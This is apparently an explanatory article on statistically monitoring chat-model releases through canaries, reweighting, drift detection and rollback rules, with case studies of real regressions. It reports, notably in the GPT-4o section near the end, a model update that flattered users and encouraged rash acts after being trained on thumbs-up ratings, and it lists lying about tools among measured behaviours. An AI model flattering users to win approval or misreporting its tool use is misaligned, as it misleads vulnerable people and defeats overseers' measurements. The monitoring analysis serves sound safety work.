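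A higher rate within one kind of request still doesn't prove that the model changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tracks "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation leaves users less in charge of their own judgments, in more than 500,000 interactions from Claude's user feedback, sampled by month. Over the period, the riskiest subjects became more common and the rates within them also rose, so a change in subjects can't explain the whole trend. But the data don't show whether users had become more vulnerable, had grown more comfortable revealing vulnerability, or were different people from those who gave feedback earlier. The increase built up over several months instead of jumping when a model was released, which suggests that a release alone doesn't explain it.

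### Four comparisons, from strongest to weakest

| Comparison | What it assumes | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized control group over the same period | Assignment is random, and neither group affects the other | Group sizes or opening requests differ |
| Replay of the same conversations through both models | Replay behaves like the live service, and old conversations resemble new ones | The old model's rate in replay differs from its live rate |
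| Reweighting to a fixed traffic mix | Requests within a category are equally risky in both periods, and every category has enough data | The estimate moves when the team splits a category, or a few weights dominate |
| Before-and-after comparison | Only the model changed | The rate moved before the release, or moved where the old model was still running |

A randomized control group comes first because it needs no list of categories. Random assignment balances all kinds of requests between the groups, including kinds the team hasn't thought of. The team can check this balance on the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before either model answers. With 100,000 conversations in each group and 10% of them personal, the difference between the groups' shares of personal conversations has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. A gap of half a point is almost four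 standard errors, so the team should look for a fault in the assignment before comparing harm rates.

Replay keeps the traffic identical, since both models answer the same prompts. It ranks below a live control because of the environment errors described earlier and because no user reacts to the answers.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

When there is no control group and no replay, a team can adjust the new period's data to the old period's mix. Each response is weighted by its category's share in the old period divided by its share in the new one. In the holiday example, coding responses get a weight of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and personal ones get 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Of every 100,000 responses in the holiday period, 0.8 are harmful coding answers and 10 are harmful personal ones. The weighted count is 0.8 × 1.125 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.9, so the apparent regression disappears after the adjustment.

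Reweighting by category works only if the categories capture everything that changed in the traffic. Suppose 80% of personal conversations are about everyday advice, with 10 harmful answers per 100,000, and 20% are with people in crisis, with 210 per 100,000. The rate for personal conversations is then 50 per 100,000. If the crisis share grows to 30%, the rate rises to 70 with no change in the model, and weights based on "coding" and "personal" can't correct for it. To look for such shifts, the team can split its categories more finely and see whether the estimate moves. It can also reweight one week of the old model's traffic to match another week. If the two weeks' rates still differ, something unmeasured is changing.

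Extreme weights are a separate problem. Suppose a developer first releases a model to business customers, whose traffic is only 0.1% personal, and wants to estimate the harm rate for the general public, whose traffic is 10% personal. Each personal conversation gets a weight of 100. A sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 100 personal ones, most likely with no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the harm rate in personal conversations could still be as high as 3,000 per 100,000, which would add 300 per 100,000 to the public's overall rate. A single harmful answer in those conversations would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimate. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier, but it counts personal conversations for less than their share of public traffic. It is better to report that the sample contains almost no evidence about personal conversations.

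A team can also estimate the weights without categories. It trains a classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) to tell the old period's texts from the new period's, then gives more weight to old texts that resemble the new ones. Leong tried this on 300 labeled examples for each of four safety classifiers after a shift in their inputs. With so few examples and 768 to 4,096 numbers in each embedding, the software could separate the two sets perfectly. For three of the four safety classifiers, every old example was scored as equally unlike the new data and given the minimum weight, 0.1. Because equal weights don't change the result, the correction had stopped working without any warning.

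The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, made this failure look like a success. A low value warns that a few weights dominate, but here it was about 300 out of 300. In one kind of shift, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed the problem for two of the classifiers. The correction then raised the share of prediction sets containing the true label, which should be 90%, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 numbers, it failed again for both. The old examples in this test were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a much cruder change than a shift in traffic, so the control Leong ran is more transferable than the exact figures. He split one unshifted set of texts at random and estimated weights between the halves. The weights should all have been about equal, but for one classifier 30% of them sat at the minimum.

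### How much rates move under one model

Comparing behavior rates before and after a release is the weakest method because the rates change over time even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in each category's rate under a single GPT-5-series model with the change in that rate from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

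The finding has two important confounds. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments, so "the same model" was not always the same product. Some of the weekly variation must also be chance. The roughly 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or about 15,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 unsafe self-harm answers per 100,000 conversations, a week's sample would contain less than one on average. Williams and colleagues left out weeks with less than half the usual sample, but the remaining samples are still small. The result is a good reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons, but it is a poor estimate of how much users' behavior varies.

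A team that can only compare behavior before and after a release can measure its background variation by running the same comparison on the old model's logs, around dates when nothing was released. If the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more around 5 of 20 such dates, a rule that calls a 1.5-fold change a regression has a false alarm rate of about 25%. The team also needs to know what else changed on the release date, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of overlapping changes, such as the several that overlapped in Claude Code in spring 2026.

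### When the new model changes what people ask

Holidays and news events change the traffic whichever model is running, but a new model can also change it. People bring tasks that the old model couldn't do, rephrase requests that the new one refuses, and continue conversations that its earlier answers have shaped.

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this kind of effect in a randomized experiment with image generators. They had 1,893 people try to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts, without telling them which model they were using. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity score. The researchers then separated two effects:

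model effect = DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2 users' prompts − DALL-E 2 on those same prompts

prompting effect = DALL-E 3 on its own users' prompts − DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2 users' prompts

The model effect was 0.0084, about 51% of the total. The rest came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, and they more often refined their last attempt instead of starting again. Running those prompts on DALL-E 2 brought no significant gain, so the change in prompting helped only with the better model.

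A replay of the old users' prompts would have found only half the difference that real users experienced. The experiment was about picture quality in sessions of up to 25 minutes, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is for harmful answers from a chat model. But it shows that people can adapt within minutes, and a canary of a few days would detect at least this early adaptation.

Whether to count such a shift depends on its cause. Suppose personal conversations make up 10% of the control group's traffic but 15% of the canary group's, because people find the new model easier to talk to. The harm rates for each kind of request are unchanged, at 50 for personal conversations and 1 for everything else, so the overall rate is 5.9 in the control group and 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.4 in the canary group. Reweighting the canary group to the control group's mix would give 5.9 and show no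 regression. This correctly reflects how the model answers a given request, but releasing the model would still raise the overall harm rate by 42%.

The 42% is the figure to use for the release decision. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, so any later difference in their traffic is an effect of the new model. If the same shift appears in both groups, the new model didn't cause it. The team can safely reweight by things settled before assignment, such as a user's country or last month's usage, but adjusting for the topics people raised during the canary would remove part of the effect being measured. The topic-adjusted figure is still worth reporting next to the unadjusted one, because comparing them helps the team choose a remedy. If the model answers personal questions as safely as before but attracts more of them, better safeguards in those conversations may help more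 than retraining.

Retries after refusals can make a rate per response misleading. If 1,000 people each ask the old model once for dangerous instructions, and it gives harmful help in 2% of responses, it produces 20 harmful answers. Suppose the new model gives harmful help in only 1.5% of responses, but its refusals are so vague that the same people ask twice on average. It then produces 30 harmful answers in 2,000 responses. The number of harmful answers has risen by half even though the rate per response has fallen by a quarter.

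Counting harmful answers per assigned user, or per assigned conversation if that is the unit of assignment, avoids this. The per-user count also captures changes in how much people use the model. If people with the new model hold 12 conversations a week instead of 10, and the rate of harmful answers per conversation is unchanged, each user receives 20% more harmful answers on average. The new model may also be more useful to them, but the team should know it is making that tradeoff.

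### Comparing first turns with later turns

When the team assigns whole conversations to one model or the other, both models receive the same distribution of opening messages. A difference in their first answers is therefore the new model's direct effect and doesn't include users' reactions to it, except through memories saved in earlier conversations. Differences in later answers also reflect what the user and the model have said since.

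Suppose the results look like this:

| Harmful per 100,000 responses | Control group | Canary group |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 4 | 4 |
| Later answers | 6 | 12 |

The new model may handle long conversations worse regardless of which model wrote the history, or its own earlier answers may have made the later turns harder to answer well. To find out, the team can replay the later turns of the control group's conversations through both models. If the new model's rate is about twice the old one's, it handles long conversations worse even when the old model wrote the history. If the two rates are about equal, the more likely cause is the histories the new model helped create. Testing only first answers would have missed the regression in either case.

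Only conversations that users choose to continue reach a tenth turn. If the new model keeps distressed people talking longer, more of its later responses go to them, and its rate of harmful later responses rises even if it treats each person as well as the old model did. Dividing the number of harmful later responses by the number of conversations assigned to each model, including those that ended early, gives a fair comparison of total harm.

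When the team assigns users, rather than individual conversations, to a model, the new model can influence a person's second conversation before it starts. Only the first message of each user's first conversation after assignment is free of that influence.

Some model-induced changes will not show up in a small canary. Users share prompts, and other companies build tools around a model once it is widely available. Williams and colleagues list new applications, tools and connectors among the reasons past traffic could be a poor guide to a new model's traffic. A canary that gives the model to 1% of users for a week measures how those users adapt in that week, and adaptation after a full release could be larger.

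### Detecting a shift in the inputs

Monitoring the inputs can reveal a change in traffic before the team has graded enough answers to see any effect on harm. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured how much prompts changed in WildChat, a public collection of chats, between April 2023 and May 2024. It used MAUVE, which groups texts by their embeddings and compares how often each group occurs in two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Prompts from different times averaged 0.54, while prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, averaged 0.05, even though all of them were in English. A developer that starts its release in a single region may therefore learn little about how the model will behave elsewhere, and reweighting is likely to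 produce the extreme weights described above.

They also fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set of prompts and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts, and judged which were better. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users. These loss rates don't measure how much worse the answers were, and GPT-4o did not check the answers for harm.

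An alarm from an input monitor shows only that something changed. Leong tested a monitor that compares a safety classifier's scores on recent prompts with its scores on a reference sample. The false alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those in the reference sample, but 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and fiction, because the monitor reacts to any difference in scores. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. A team should set its thresholds using real traffic from ordinary weeks, including weekends.

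Small, persistent shifts are harder to catch. In Leong's simulations, this monitor reliably raised an alarm only when the unusual prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect them at 4%, after about 930 prompts. But on the mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

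*WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that tries to diagnose the cause of a change as well as detect it. Like the always-valid tests in the previous section, it bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, but it adapts its reference to mild shifts in the input traffic so that they do not set off an alarm. When it does raise an alarm, it classifies the problem either as a changed relationship between inputs and correct labels or as inputs far outside the range seen before. The method is designed for prediction tasks with a known correct label. A chat model would need a grader's label instead, and the grader's errors could look like a change in the relationship between inputs and correct labels.

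In a canary, the place where the shift appears helps to identify the cause:

| Where the inputs shift | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Opening messages, in both groups | A change in users or events outside the test |
| Opening messages, in one group only | Faulty assignment or logging |
| Later messages, in the canary group only | Users reacting to the new model |

### Comparing two models while the traffic moves

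A control group protects the comparison from drift only if the team compares the groups within each period. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a week, and the new model is identical to the old one. In the first week, the canary gets 1% of conversations and the harm rate is 5.9 per 100,000. In the second week, the team widens the canary to 25% and the holidays raise the rate to 10.8. Most of the canary group's conversations come from the second week, so its pooled rate is 10.6, while the control group's is 8.0. The new model looks 32% worse, although the two groups had the same rate in each week.

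The remedy is to calculate the difference for each week, or for each stage if the mix was stable within it, and then average the differences. The always-valid test on flagged outputs does the equivalent automatically if the team updates the canary's share as soon as it widens the release.

Drift can also change which model is better during the test. Suppose the old model's rates are 4 for coding and 20 for personal conversations, and the new model's are 8 and 16. With 10% personal conversations, the new model is worse overall, at 8.8 against 5.6. With 70%, it is better, at 13.6 against 15.2. A service whose traffic moves between such mixes will get different verdicts in different weeks, each correct for that week's traffic. If the team reports the rates for each kind of request, it can work out the overall rate for whatever mix it expects next.

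Comparing the new model only with the old one can also miss drift that harms both. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* examines systems that retrain a classifier when their data change and then put the retrained version through a canary. In the first stage, the new classifier serves 20% of inputs and both versions are scored on those inputs, so they face the same drift. The new version passes this check if it does about as well as the old one, even if both have become useless. The system therefore requires the new version to beat a trivial rule that always predicts the most common class. It also rolls back if the incoming data look corrupted, because accuracy on corrupted inputs is not a reliable measure of the model. For a chat model, the fixed limits on severe harms described earlier can serve as the minimum standard.

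In its experiments on 13 data streams, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 when retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction. This is probably because the canary delayed the adoption of new models. At the default settings, a full cycle from the onset of drift to the adoption of a new model took about 6,400 predictions, and the canary accounted for 3,700 of them. During much of that time the system kept using a classifier that no longer fitted its data. The same could happen with a language model if, for example, a new scam spreads and only the new version recognizes it. But these experiments counted every wrong prediction as equally bad, and a developer whose new model may give unsafe answers about self-harm would treat some errors as far more serious than others.

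## Widening the release or rolling it back

During a canary, the confidence sequence gives a range of plausible values for how much more often the new model shows a behavior than the old one. The team must use that range to decide whether to continue to a larger stage, hold and collect more data, or roll back.

### The largest tolerable increase

Before the canary starts, the team chooses how large an increase in each behavior it would accept in return for what the new model does better. Suppose it will accept anything below 1.5 times the old rate. The results then lead to decisions like these:

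| Range for new rate ÷ old rate | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.3 | An increase of 1.5 times is ruled out | Continue |
| 0.6 to 2.4 | No change and a doubling are both plausible | Hold |
| 1.2 to 3.1 | The new model is worse, possibly much worse | Roll back |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | The new model is worse, but within the tolerance | Depends on the behavior |

The team needs a rule in advance for a result like the last one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule. Spotify ships a change only if at least one metric the change was meant to improve has improved significantly, every guardrail metric has stayed within its tolerance, no metric is significantly worse, and the test passes checks such as whether users were split as planned. Spotify would therefore not ship a change with a range of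 1.1 to 1.4. A model developer might apply that rule to unsafe answers about self-harm and be more lenient about needless requests for confirmation.

Some teams continue the rollout whenever a test finds "no significant difference", but under that rule a regression is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose the old rate is 10 flagged outputs per 100,000 conversations and the new model has doubled it. In the first 10,000 canary conversations, the team should expect one flagged output at the old rate and two at the doubled rate. A test at the 5% level needs at least four to declare a regression, so the doubled rate would pass 86% of the time. Spotify's guardrail tests instead assume that the change is worse by the full tolerance unless the data show otherwise. Ten thousand conversations are too few to show that here, so the team would hold the release at its current size.

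*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant's pre-release gate, which has the same three outcomes. The gate passes a build that meets all five targets, such as passing 95% of safety tests. It rejects a build if any score falls below 70% of its target, and holds the rest for engineers to examine. In 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds, both for failing to cite evidence. Thresholds like these suit common failures, but a build that failed a third of its safety tests would only be held, because the rejection threshold for safety is 66.5% (70% of 95%).

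A hold also needs a deadline. The system described in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* withdraws the new model if its labels stop arriving before a time limit. The system compares measured accuracies against a fixed margin. The paper acknowledges that repeated checks raise the rate of false rollbacks and gives a confidence sequence as one way to control that rate.

### Stricter limits for worse harms

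A team can be stricter about a severe harm by tolerating a smaller increase or by rolling back on weaker evidence. Here is one possible set of limits for a service with 10 million conversations a day, based on GPT-5.4's published rates. The last column is the always-valid score that triggers a rollback. Rolling back at a score of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, and rolling back at 850 limits it to about 0.12%.

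| Behavior | Rate per 100,000 | Tolerable increase | Extra cases a day at the limit | Rollback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe self-harm answers | 3.7 | 1.25 times | 93 | 100 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 1.5 times | 1,950 | 850 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 1.1 times | 3,223 | 850 |

Small increases take a lot of data to rule out. For self-harm, ruling out a 1.25-fold increase takes about 3 million canary conversations, even with an unlimited control group. Collecting that many takes 30 days at 1% of traffic, so the team can require this check only at a stage with more traffic.

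Applying the same ratio limit to every behavior would block many releases. In OpenAI's figures, at least six of the 20 categories rose more than 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including hate, emotional reliance and lying about tools. If a canary had measured the same increases, a 1.5-fold limit would have stopped GPT-5.4. Perhaps it should have, but a team should check before a release whether it would override its own limits, which it can do by applying them to past releases and seeing which ones they would have stopped. Davidovič and Beyer describe a similar exercise at Google called near-miss analysis, in which engineers read reports on large outages and look for those that the canary service could have prevented but didn't.

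False rollbacks also do harm. Suppose a new model halves the rate of fabricated facts, from 322 to 161 per 100,000. A false rollback that delays it by a week would result in about 113,000 more fabricated answers. Missing a real doubling of unsafe self-harm answers for a week would add about 2,600 unsafe answers. By this count, the delay does more harm unless an unsafe self-harm answer is at least 44 times as bad as a fabricated fact. Many people would say it is, which is a reason to accept more false alarms for self-harm than for milder behaviors.

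Sometimes the team can return only part of the traffic to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested sending back the 10% of requests on which the new version seemed most likely to make an error that the old one had avoided. For the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, the better of two warning signals caught 29% of those errors on a set of coding problems, and reverting the flagged requests raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other updates, reverting brought no clear gain because it also lost correct answers from the new version. Partial rollback is more promising when the regression affects a kind of request that the team can easily recognize.

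### Testing many behaviors at once

Splitting the 5% limit on false rollbacks equally among 20 behaviors raises the required score for each from 20 to 400. Because the score grows by multiplication and 400 is 20 × 20, each behavior needs roughly twice the data, as with a fixed sample size. An unequal split can reduce the data needed for severe harms. If three of them get 1% each and the other 17 behaviors share the remaining 2%, the three need about 1.5 times the data of a single test and the others about 2.3 times. Cook reports that LaunchDarkly added a correction for multiple comparisons when it adopted sequential testing.

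Widening the release needs a different correction, because every behavior has to pass. Tracking 19 other behaviors doesn't make a model with a serious regression in one more likely to pass, so each test can keep its full 5% limit. But each added test gives a good model another chance to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all ten pass less than 11% of the time.

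Their remedy is to divide the allowed chance of a miss among the guardrails. For 20 behaviors and an overall power of 80%, each test needs 99% power, which takes about 2.5 times as much data as 80% power. Adding a behavior therefore slows every release, even if that behavior never changes.

### How much harm happens before the alarm

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, with 1% on the new model and the rest in the control group. For simplicity, suppose also that a perfect grader reads every conversation and the team tests one behavior. The always-valid test that bets on a doubling then takes these average times. The last column covers a further 36 hours, with 12 for grading and 24 for returning users to the old model, about as long as OpenAI needed for that step in April 2025.

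| Rate per 100,000, old → new | Time until the evidence is sufficient | Extra harmful outputs by then | Extra in the next 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 100 | 1.2 hours | 5 | 135 |
| 10 → 20 | 19 hours | 8 | 15 |
| 1 → 2 | 8 days | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 → 0.02 (1 → 2 in 10 million) | 2.2 years | 8 | 0.015 |

If a release doubles the rate of a harm, it produces about eight extra harmful outputs before the evidence is sufficient, however rare the harm is. The test requires the same number of flagged outputs each time, though a rarer harm takes longer to produce them. With the score of 400 for 20 behaviors, both the detection time and the number of extra harmful outputs double.

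For a tenfold increase, nearly all the harm happens between collecting the evidence and restoring the old model. A better statistical test could prevent at most five harmful outputs, while cutting grading and rollback from 36 hours to 6 would prevent about 110.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends watching 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. On a service this large, that would catch most doublings of a harm that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. On a service with 100,000 conversations a day, watching 10% for 48 hours covers only 20,000 conversations. The same harm would appear in about two of them, or four if its rate had doubled.

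### Widening as the evidence arrives

A fixed calendar is the easiest way to schedule a release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example from Uber in which a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day at each stage. But a stage can begin before the results of the previous one arrive. Suppose the new model raises the rate of a harmful output from 10 to 100 per 100,000, grading takes two days and rollback takes one. By the time the alarm sounds, the model is serving 20% of traffic, and it produces about 2,400 extra harmful outputs before the old model is back. If the team had stayed at 1%, there would have been about 275.

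Zhao and colleagues also propose schedules that depend on the data. One of them releases the feature to everyone only when the test has enough power to detect the smallest difference the developer cares about. For a canary, the team can get the same result by reversing its bet, so that it assumes the harm rate has doubled and bets that it hasn't. When the score from this bet reaches 20, the team can rule out a doubling, because a model that had doubled the rate would reach that score at most 5% of the time.

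| Share on the new model | What the team rules out before moving on | Average wait if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | A doubling of harms at 10 per 100,000 | 1 day |
| 5% | A doubling of harms at 1 per 100,000 | 1.9 days |
| 25% | A 1.5-fold increase in harms at 1 per 100,000 | 1.3 days |

If grading takes 12 hours per stage and one behavior decides each stage, full release takes just under six days on average. A team with 20 behaviors has to wait for the slowest one. Grading delays can make up much of the total time. In the experiments in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, waiting for labels took up 1,600 of the canary's 3,700 predictions.

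The waits in the table are based on evidence from earlier stages as well as the current one. Without the earlier evidence, the 25% stage would take 1.8 days instead of 1.3. Evidence also carries over in the test for harm. If a rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000, a typical score on Uber's calendar is 1.5 after the first day and 8.9 after the second, and it passes 20 about three hours into the third. If the team reset the score at each stage, it would pass 20 about 12 hours into the third day. The evidence carries over only while the new model stays the same, so if the system prompt changes between stages, the score has to restart at 1.

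A team can also limit the total harm the release may do. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set a harm budget in advance and give each stage the largest exposure that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below a chosen limit. Here is a simplified version with a budget of 100 extra harmful outputs:

1. After two days at 1%, the new model has served 200,000 conversations. The upper end of the confidence sequence is 8 extra harmful outputs per 100,000.
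2. At worst, the model has caused 16 extra harmful outputs, so 84 remain in the budget.
3. At 8 per 100,000, those 84 allow about 1.05 million more conversations.
4. The next stage will last one day, plus 36 hours for grading and a possible rollback. Spread over two and a half days, 1.05 million conversations are about 4% of traffic.
5. Suppose that stage is clean and lowers the upper end to 3 per 100,000. The worst case for all 1.25 million conversations so far is then 38, and the remaining 62 allow the next stage to cover about 8% of traffic.

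The budget allows wider exposure as uncertainty falls, even if part of it has already been used. In simulations where the budget could be exceeded at most 5% of the time, Li and colleagues' method exceeded it about 1.2% of the time. The method failed when the new version became steadily worse during the release, because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. If a model's harm grows as users become attached to it, a budget based on the first week would be too large.

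### Monitoring after full release

After a full release, no control group remains, but behavior can still change when the developer edits the system prompt or the serving code, or when users do something new. The score from the canary test is poorly suited to detecting these later changes because it shrinks while the harm rate stays the same. Suppose a harm at a rate of 1 per 100,000 produces 100 flagged outputs a day, and the team bets on a 20% increase. A typical day with no change multiplies the score by about 0.17. After 100 such days, the score is so close to zero that it would take another 96 days to reach 20 if the rate then rose by 20%.

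A CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") solves this by not letting past quiet days count against a new increase:

today's score = (probability of today's count if the rate has risen / probability if it has not) × the larger of yesterday's score and 1

After the 20% increase, a typical day has 120 flagged outputs and multiplies the score by about 6.5, so a score of 1 passes 1,000 in about four days. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds 1 to yesterday's score instead of taking the larger of that score and 1.

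A chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so it is usually judged by the average time until the first one. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to build such charts from e-processes. If the alarm threshold is 1,000 and the team updates the score daily, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. If the team monitors 20 behaviors, each with that threshold, the guaranteed average time to the first false alarm falls to 50 days. Raising each threshold to 20,000 restores the guarantee to 1,000 days but lengthens detection time in the example to about five days. A team can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often slows detection.

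An e-detector doesn't need an exact model of normal behavior. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores, defining "no change" as an average point difference of −1 or lower. Their detector raises an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A model developer could similarly define "no change" as any harm rate up to the highest seen in ordinary weeks, so that routine variation doesn't set off alarms. When there is no reliable normal level, the developer could instead use a backward confidence sequence, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as suited to detecting a change in an average from any value to any other.

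None of these charts can separate a change in the model from a change in traffic. To do that, the team can keep a small random group of users on the old model. If that group is 1% of users, the always-valid test would detect a doubling in harmful outputs from 10 to 20 per 100,000 in about a day, almost as fast as a 1% canary. But by then the new model, serving 99% of traffic, would have produced nearly 1,000 extra harmful outputs, compared with eight in the canary. The holdback group is therefore a poor substitute for a canary, and it requires the developer to keep two models running, but it helps show whether a later increase comes from the new model.

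The team sends the same set of prompts to the service every day, so a shift in the answers has to come from the model, its instructions or the software around it. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. If, out of 1,000 prompts, a new version refuses 50 that the old one answered and answers 50 that the old one refused, the refusal rate stays the same, but this measure is 10%. A change can be an improvement, so the team uses the measure to find which requests to read. It doesn't detect a correct answer that becomes a wrong one. Random sampling also produces some changes between two runs of the same model, and the team can run the old version twice to see how many to expect.

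*RADE* also recommends a second set of fresh prompts for each update, because the fixed set can become outdated. The two sets need separate scores. Maiorano's question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over four weeks, and the success rate fell as the questions became harder.

### Harms that a canary cannot screen

Some harms are so severe that even one is too many, such as giving someone working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon or an agent destroying a hospital's records. A canary can only count these after they happen. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that such a harm would occur less than once a year on this service, the team would need about 11 billion conversations without one, which is three years of full traffic. The team therefore has to assess these risks before anyone uses the model, using tests designed to provoke the harms. It can also limit the damage by restricting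 the model's tools and who can access it.

Other harms take time to develop. If users typically become dependent on a model after two months of daily conversations, a team won't see it during a six-day release. People who want to misuse a model may also need weeks to find a method that works. A team can look for slow harms by keeping each user on the same model, old or new, for months, but it has to choose how many users get the new one. If it keeps only 1% on the old model, the other 99% will have had months of exposure by the time a difference appears. If it limits the new model to 5%, fewer people are exposed, but everyone else waits months for its improvements.

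## Three regressions that staged testing let through

OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how their products got worse after passing the companies' own tests. The three accounts below come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and published few of the underlying test results. Journalists and users have filled in some gaps, and in places they contradict the companies.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

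OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users and encouraged those who were angry or about to do something rash. After watching usage and feedback for two days, the company decided on Sunday to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to soften the behavior and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Free users had it back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

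The update had passed several checks by then. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, comparing versions across separate groups much as a canary does. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

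Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. In OpenAI's account, some of them felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this is right, staff had named the fault before the release. In both accounts, the company released HH because of its results with users.

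More data on the same metrics would not have helped. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a new reward signal in training, and later concluded that the update had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn them in the test, whether it became more useful or more flattering. If users preferred the new model's answer in 55% of side-by-side comparisons, the result would be about 3 standard errors above an even split with 1,000 comparisons and about 32 with 100,000, so the larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the answers.

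A grader for flattery would probably have needed only a few hundred conversations in each group to detect a rise in the share of flattering responses from 5% to 10%. OpenAI had no such evaluation in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The rollback also restored a version with a milder form of the same fault. That version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Comparing HH with a control group running GG would therefore have measured only how much worse HH was than an already sycophantic model. A team can avoid this by also grading several older versions, so it knows which one is safe to restore.

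### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's first case involved three faults in the software that runs Claude. They overlapped, and each produced different symptoms.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5, with many more requests from August 29 | Worse answers | Fix deployed from September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 |
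| A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code | August 28 for Opus 4 and 4.1, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug in the step that picks the next word | August 25 or 26 | The most probable word sometimes dropped out, certainly in Haiku 3.5 and possibly in other models | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

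The compiler bug escaped testing even though engineers had worked on a related problem. In December 2024, they noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable next word when the randomness setting was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

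Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, had engineers try the system, and released changes to small canary groups first. None of these steps caught the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the finished task can miss them.

A check for the symptom itself would have been more sensitive. Suppose foreign characters normally appear in 1 in a million English answers, and the wrong setting raised that to 1 in 10,000. In 100,000 answers from each group, a simple character check would flag about 10 in the canary group and most likely none in the control group. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

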